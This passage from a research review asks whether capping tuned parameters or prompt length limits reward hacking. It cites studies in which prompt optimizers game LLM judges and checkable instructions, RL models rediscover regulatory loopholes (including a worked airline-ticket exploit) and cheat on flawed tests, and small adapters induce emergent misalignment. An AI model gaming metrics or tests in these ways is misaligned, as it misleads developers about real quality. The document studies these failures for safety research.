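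However, the two worst gaps may be equal. If the worst exploit available is a short one, the cap reduces the worst gap only if it is shorter than that exploit. The result also can't be used to rank prompts against adapters unless someone shows that the adapter can reproduce every behaviour the prompt can. And it concerns only the worst system in each set, which may not be the system the optimizer finds, the one that matters in practice.

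Wahi illustrates this with a made-up system that has five possible answers. The two answers that score highest on the metric are rare and poor. The system draws several candidates and returns the one with the highest score, so only the number of candidates is tuned. The table is calculated from the probabilities and scores in the example.

| Candidates drawn | Expected score on the metric | Expected quality |
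|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Choosing a number from 1 to 4,096 takes 12 bits. As the number of candidates increases to eight, optimizing the metric more than doubles the quality. By a hundred candidates, quality has fallen slightly below where it started, although the score is still rising.

The same example includes another system with one tuned number, which shifts probability along a fixed scale up to a set limit. With the same metric, its best-scoring setting has a quality of 0.60, because the limit keeps it from concentrating on the worst of the rare answers. But when the metric instead overrates a bad answer that the system already gives half the time, quality falls from 0.31 to 0.04 despite the same limit. How well a cap protects quality depends on which answers the metric scores wrongly, and the developer usually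 doesn't know that.

### Smaller changes in behaviour

Limiting behavioural distance gives a more direct guarantee. Let the metric's error on an answer be its score minus the answer's quality, and suppose that all errors lie within a range of width $M$. When tuning moves probability from some answers to others, the expected error changes by at most $M$ times the amount of probability moved. Pinsker's inequality limits that amount to $\sqrt{d/2}$, where $d$ is the KL divergence from the untuned system, averaged over cases and calculated with natural logarithms. Wahi puts the two steps together:

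$$|g(\pi)-g(\pi_0)|\le M\sqrt{\frac{d(\pi,\pi_0)}{2}},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the untuned system.

When the checker's approval rate rose from 50% to 90%, the divergence $d$ was 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats. With $M=1$, the bound allows the metric's error to grow by up to 43 percentage points. One added sentence could cause that shift in approval, so a cap on words or weights doesn't ensure the small $d$ that this guarantee needs.

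A limit on distance also restricts honest improvement. If quality lies between 0 and 1, the same inequality shows that raising it by $t$ requires a divergence of at least $2t^2$, so a gain of 12 percentage points needs $d\ge0.029$. At that distance, the metric's error can also grow by up to 12 points if $M=1$, or by up to 24 points if the metric can both overrate and underrate answers by the full amount ($M=2$). A limit loose enough to allow a 12-point improvement therefore cannot rule out a 12-point exploit, although this bound is a worst case and the actual error may be much smaller.

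Distance is also a poor way to rank systems by risk. Wahi gives a counterexample with three answers, all with zero quality. The metric wrongly gives the second answer a score of 1, so the proxy gap equals the probability of that answer.

| System | Probabilities of the three answers | Divergence from untuned | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Large change | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
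| Small change | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The small change raises the probability of the answer that fools the metric by 0.07, and the large change lowers it. The bound permits an increase of 0.08 for the small change, so it is nearly tight, but it still doesn't show which system is more exploitative.

### Exploits found by rewriting prompts

Prompt optimizers can find exploits without changing any weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports several from months of running automatic prompt optimization at work, mostly on contracts and compliance documents. One system had to find problems in contract clauses and explain them, and a language model judged whether its explanations matched a human reviewer's. The judge favoured certain terms, so the optimizer added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations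 rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding problems did not change.

The size of that jump is uncertain because the compliance suites had fewer than 20 cases each and the percentages come from single runs. The two rates probably cover different numbers of cases, since no single number below 20 gives both percentages. Still, the mechanism is clear from the prompt, and it would work on any new clause that the same judge graded.

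In another of Wahi's examples, an optimizer was adjusting the prompt of a code-quality judge to match reference scores from 1 to 5. It replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder, which shortened the prompt but made the judge's output unreadable to the surrounding program. That program silently entered a score of 3 whenever it couldn't read an answer. Because the reference scores clustered near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimizer chose the broken prompt. A cap on prompt length would have allowed this edit and might have encouraged it.

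Wahi's later system did cap its edits, at two changed instructions and one new example per round. Across about fifty rounds, its automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. The cap on examples blocked two of them, and both seem to have happened because the optimizer's instructions allowed more examples than the check did. A scan for text telling the system to read files or run commands caught three others, and tests caught six that had lowered the score. The checks on content and results therefore accounted for nine of the 13, though this is a small sample from one company.

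*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) measured how often optimizers game their instructions. It used 148 prompts with checkable requirements, such as a minimum number of sentences, that GPT-4o didn't satisfy every time. A language model labelled each optimized prompt as gamed or not. One optimizer changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". Others lowered word limits or banned words that the original prompt allowed. These changes make the automatic check easier to pass but restrict the answer in ways nobody asked for.

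| Prompts | Labelled as gamed | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | 1 |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% | 2.2 |
| PrefPO | 37% | 4.7 |
| TextGrad | 86% | 14.7 |

PrefPO compares the outputs of two prompts and rewrites the prompt that lost. TextGrad revises a prompt using written criticism from a language model.

Shorter prompts in the table were gamed less often, but this is weak support for a cap because TextGrad and PrefPO differ in much more than length. The two versions of PrefPO give a cleaner comparison, since they differ only in the instruction to change as little as possible. With that instruction, PrefPO kept about 95% of the gain in average pass rate and gaming was 6 points lower, though with 148 prompts that difference could easily be chance. The gaming label is also unreliable as an absolute measure, because the model applied it to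 one in eight of the original prompts, which no optimizer had touched.

### Searching for loopholes with and without weight changes

If extra tuned capacity makes exploitation worse, a method that changes a model's weights should find more exploits than one that doesn't. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared the two with a fixed budget of attempts in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated settings in which a model writes a plan and earns points under a set of rules. For 32 of them, they took real regulations and removed amendments that authorities had later added to close loopholes, to see how many of those loopholes a model would find again just by trying to score well.

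Each method used Qwen3-30B-A3B and 60 attempts per setting. The simulator, another language model, determined what each plan would do and how many points it would earn. Reinforcement learning ran for ten rounds of six attempts. After each round, the simulation added a written rule against any loophole the model had exploited, so the model had to look for others. The frozen-weight methods either sampled all 60 plans at once, prompted the model repeatedly with the growing list of rules, or generated new plans from the best earlier ones. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes each method found.

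| Method | Real regulations | Invented rules | Invented rules in fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Sampling all at once | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolutionary search | 53% | 52% | 59% |

Reinforcement learning had the clearest lead on real regulations. It matched evolutionary search on the invented rules and found fewer loopholes than two of the frozen-weight methods on the same rules in fictional settings. Liu and colleagues suggest that the invented settings are easier to exhaust because each centres on a planted loophole, while on real regulations it helps to keep adapting the search after the first success.

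The experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer removes a cap, because its reinforcement learning used a low-rank adapter, with rank 32 on the attention and MLP matrices and the output layer. Even that adapter probably had far more capacity than the run could use. The reward depended only on whether each of the six plans was valid, whether it beat the previous best and how it ranked in its group, so it provided at most about 22 bits of information per round, or 220 per setting. An adapter with 14 parameters of 16 bits each could in principle store all of that information, although ten rounds of training might not be enough to achieve this.

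The study's most striking number, a 25-fold difference in scores, comes from a single setting, about social-media engagement, in which repeated prompting never scored above 720. Wahi cautions against reading it as a general measure of how much more reinforcement learning exploits a metric. Points in these simulations have no common scale, and the two methods found much more similar shares of the loopholes.

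Liu's group also tried several restraints on three of the real regulations, where unrestrained training found 70% of the loopholes. A KL penalty, which discourages the tuned model from moving away from the original, left the figure between 67% and 73% at five different strengths. With so few updates, the model may never have moved far enough for the penalty to matter, so this is weak evidence about longer training. Resetting the adapter every three rounds gave 67%, or about one fewer loophole in thirty. A reset discards the weight change, so it resembles a cap on how far tuning can go, but the list of closed loopholes stayed in the prompt and could guide the next search. Making the model's sampling less random worked best, but the model still found 57% of the loopholes.

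A strategy with several steps can fit in a short text. In a setting about airline tickets, one of the model's plans was to book a route through the real destination and skip the last flight. The model also advised travelling with only hand luggage, because the airline would send checked bags to the end of the route, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off the booking to avoid penalties. The plan matched nine of the ten known loopholes in roughly 130 words, or about 200 to 500 bits at one to three bits per token.

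A small cap can still leave room for strategies that span a whole pipeline, which it was originally hoped to prevent. In the archive pipeline, two short sentences could tell the search step to favour documents that agree with the employee and the checker to be lenient. A 500-token instruction has ample room for both sentences. A 22-bit cap on the choice of demonstrations might prevent this strategy if the developer had checked the pool of demonstrations.

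### Few parameters and broad changes

Very small weight changes can also alter behaviour far outside the tuning task. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) describes models fine-tuned on narrow sets of harmful advice, such as bad medical answers. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated, open-ended questions (emergent misalignment). With rank-32 adapters, up to about 40% of answers were misaligned. A single rank-1 adapter on one matrix of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also produced the effect, though less often. If that adapter sits on an MLP output matrix, it has about 19,000 trained parameters, compared with the model's 14 billion.

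*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a companion paper by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, used nine rank-1 adapters to study the mechanism. The group extracted one direction from the internal activity of a misaligned model and found that removing it also suppressed misalignment in models trained on other data with larger adapters. This suggests that the different training runs strengthened much the same existing tendency, and that strengthening an existing tendency takes few parameters.

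These models learned from bad examples rather than by exploiting a metric, so the result doesn't measure how often optimizers find exploits. But it shows that training only a few parameters can still have broad effects. In the robot-arm experiments, too, training 256 numbers was enough to disrupt most of the tasks that the score didn't cover.

### Reasons to expect some protection

The best-known evidence in favour of limiting capacity comes from smaller systems. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained agents in four simulated environments with flawed proxy rewards, varying the size of the agent's network, the length of training, the precision of its actions and the noise in its observations. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. In some cases true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold.

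Those agents acquired their abilities while training on the flawed reward, so a smaller network or a shorter run meant a less capable agent. A pretrained language model already has most of its abilities before tuning. Capping the tuned parameters of a large model is therefore quite different from using a small model, and it may not give the protection that Pan's group observed.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) studied language models trained on programming problems with an incomplete, exploitable set of tests. The share of these tests passed rose to 0.86. On a complete set of tests, the share peaked at 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12. Larger models also began to reason explicitly about the flawed tests and how to satisfy them. Stopping at step 100 would have avoided most of the damage, but a developer who saw only the score on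 the flawed tests would have had no reason to stop there.

A tight cap might encourage exploitation if it makes honest success harder. Wu and Tang found that their models first tried to cheat, failed, and switched to solving problems properly, but returned to cheating when proper solutions earned too little reward. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, cheating returned sooner. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted trick was often the only success in its group of attempts and so received a large advantage. If a capped system can't learn to solve the task but can learn a 17-bit trick, the trick would be its easiest source of reward, though neither study tested this with a cap.

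Caps are more clearly useful alongside a trusted measure of quality. Suppose experts grade the archive pipeline's answers on 1,000 cases, and their grades reflect what the company really wants. The experts' grades, rather than the cap, protect against exploitation. But the generalization formula applies to those grades as well as to the flawed rating, so under a tight cap the developer can keep using the same 1,000 cases to choose between versions.

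Fresh cases graded by the original judge wouldn't help, because the same tricks would work on them. Wahi suggests another easy check: including a few cases that no honest system could pass. In one set of contract cases, agents that read stored answers scored 100%, including on a case whose reference answer made no sense. The same system scored 68.1% without access to the stored answers.

### An experiment that would measure the protection

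In the evidence so far, tuned capacity varies along with other factors, such as the optimizer, the feedback or the ability of the underlying model. A direct test would keep the model, the problems, the optimizer and the flawed metric the same and vary only the number of tuned parameters. One could train TinyLoRA adapters with 13 and 196 parameters, LoRA adapters of ranks 1, 16 and 256, and all the weights. Each size would need its own search for a good learning rate, because undertrained runs would otherwise look safe. The experimenters would also measure true quality throughout, but keep those measurements out of the optimization.

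A fair test compares capped and uncapped runs at the same score on the flawed metric. Otherwise a capped run's score could seem more honest only because the run had made less progress. If the capped system has higher quality at that score, the cap has made more of the improvement genuine. If quality is equal, the cap has only slowed the optimizer, and stopping early would have done the same.

The test should also vary the length of the exploit. In one version, a single token would fool the judge on every problem. In another, each problem would need its own arbitrary six-digit code, so 10,000 problems would require about 200,000 bits. The optimizer would need a source such as worked examples to learn the codes, because it would almost never find them from rewards alone. A cap of a few thousand bits should block most of the exploit that needs separate codes, but not the single-token one. The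 most informative cases are in between, where the exploit and honest improvement each take a few hundred bits.
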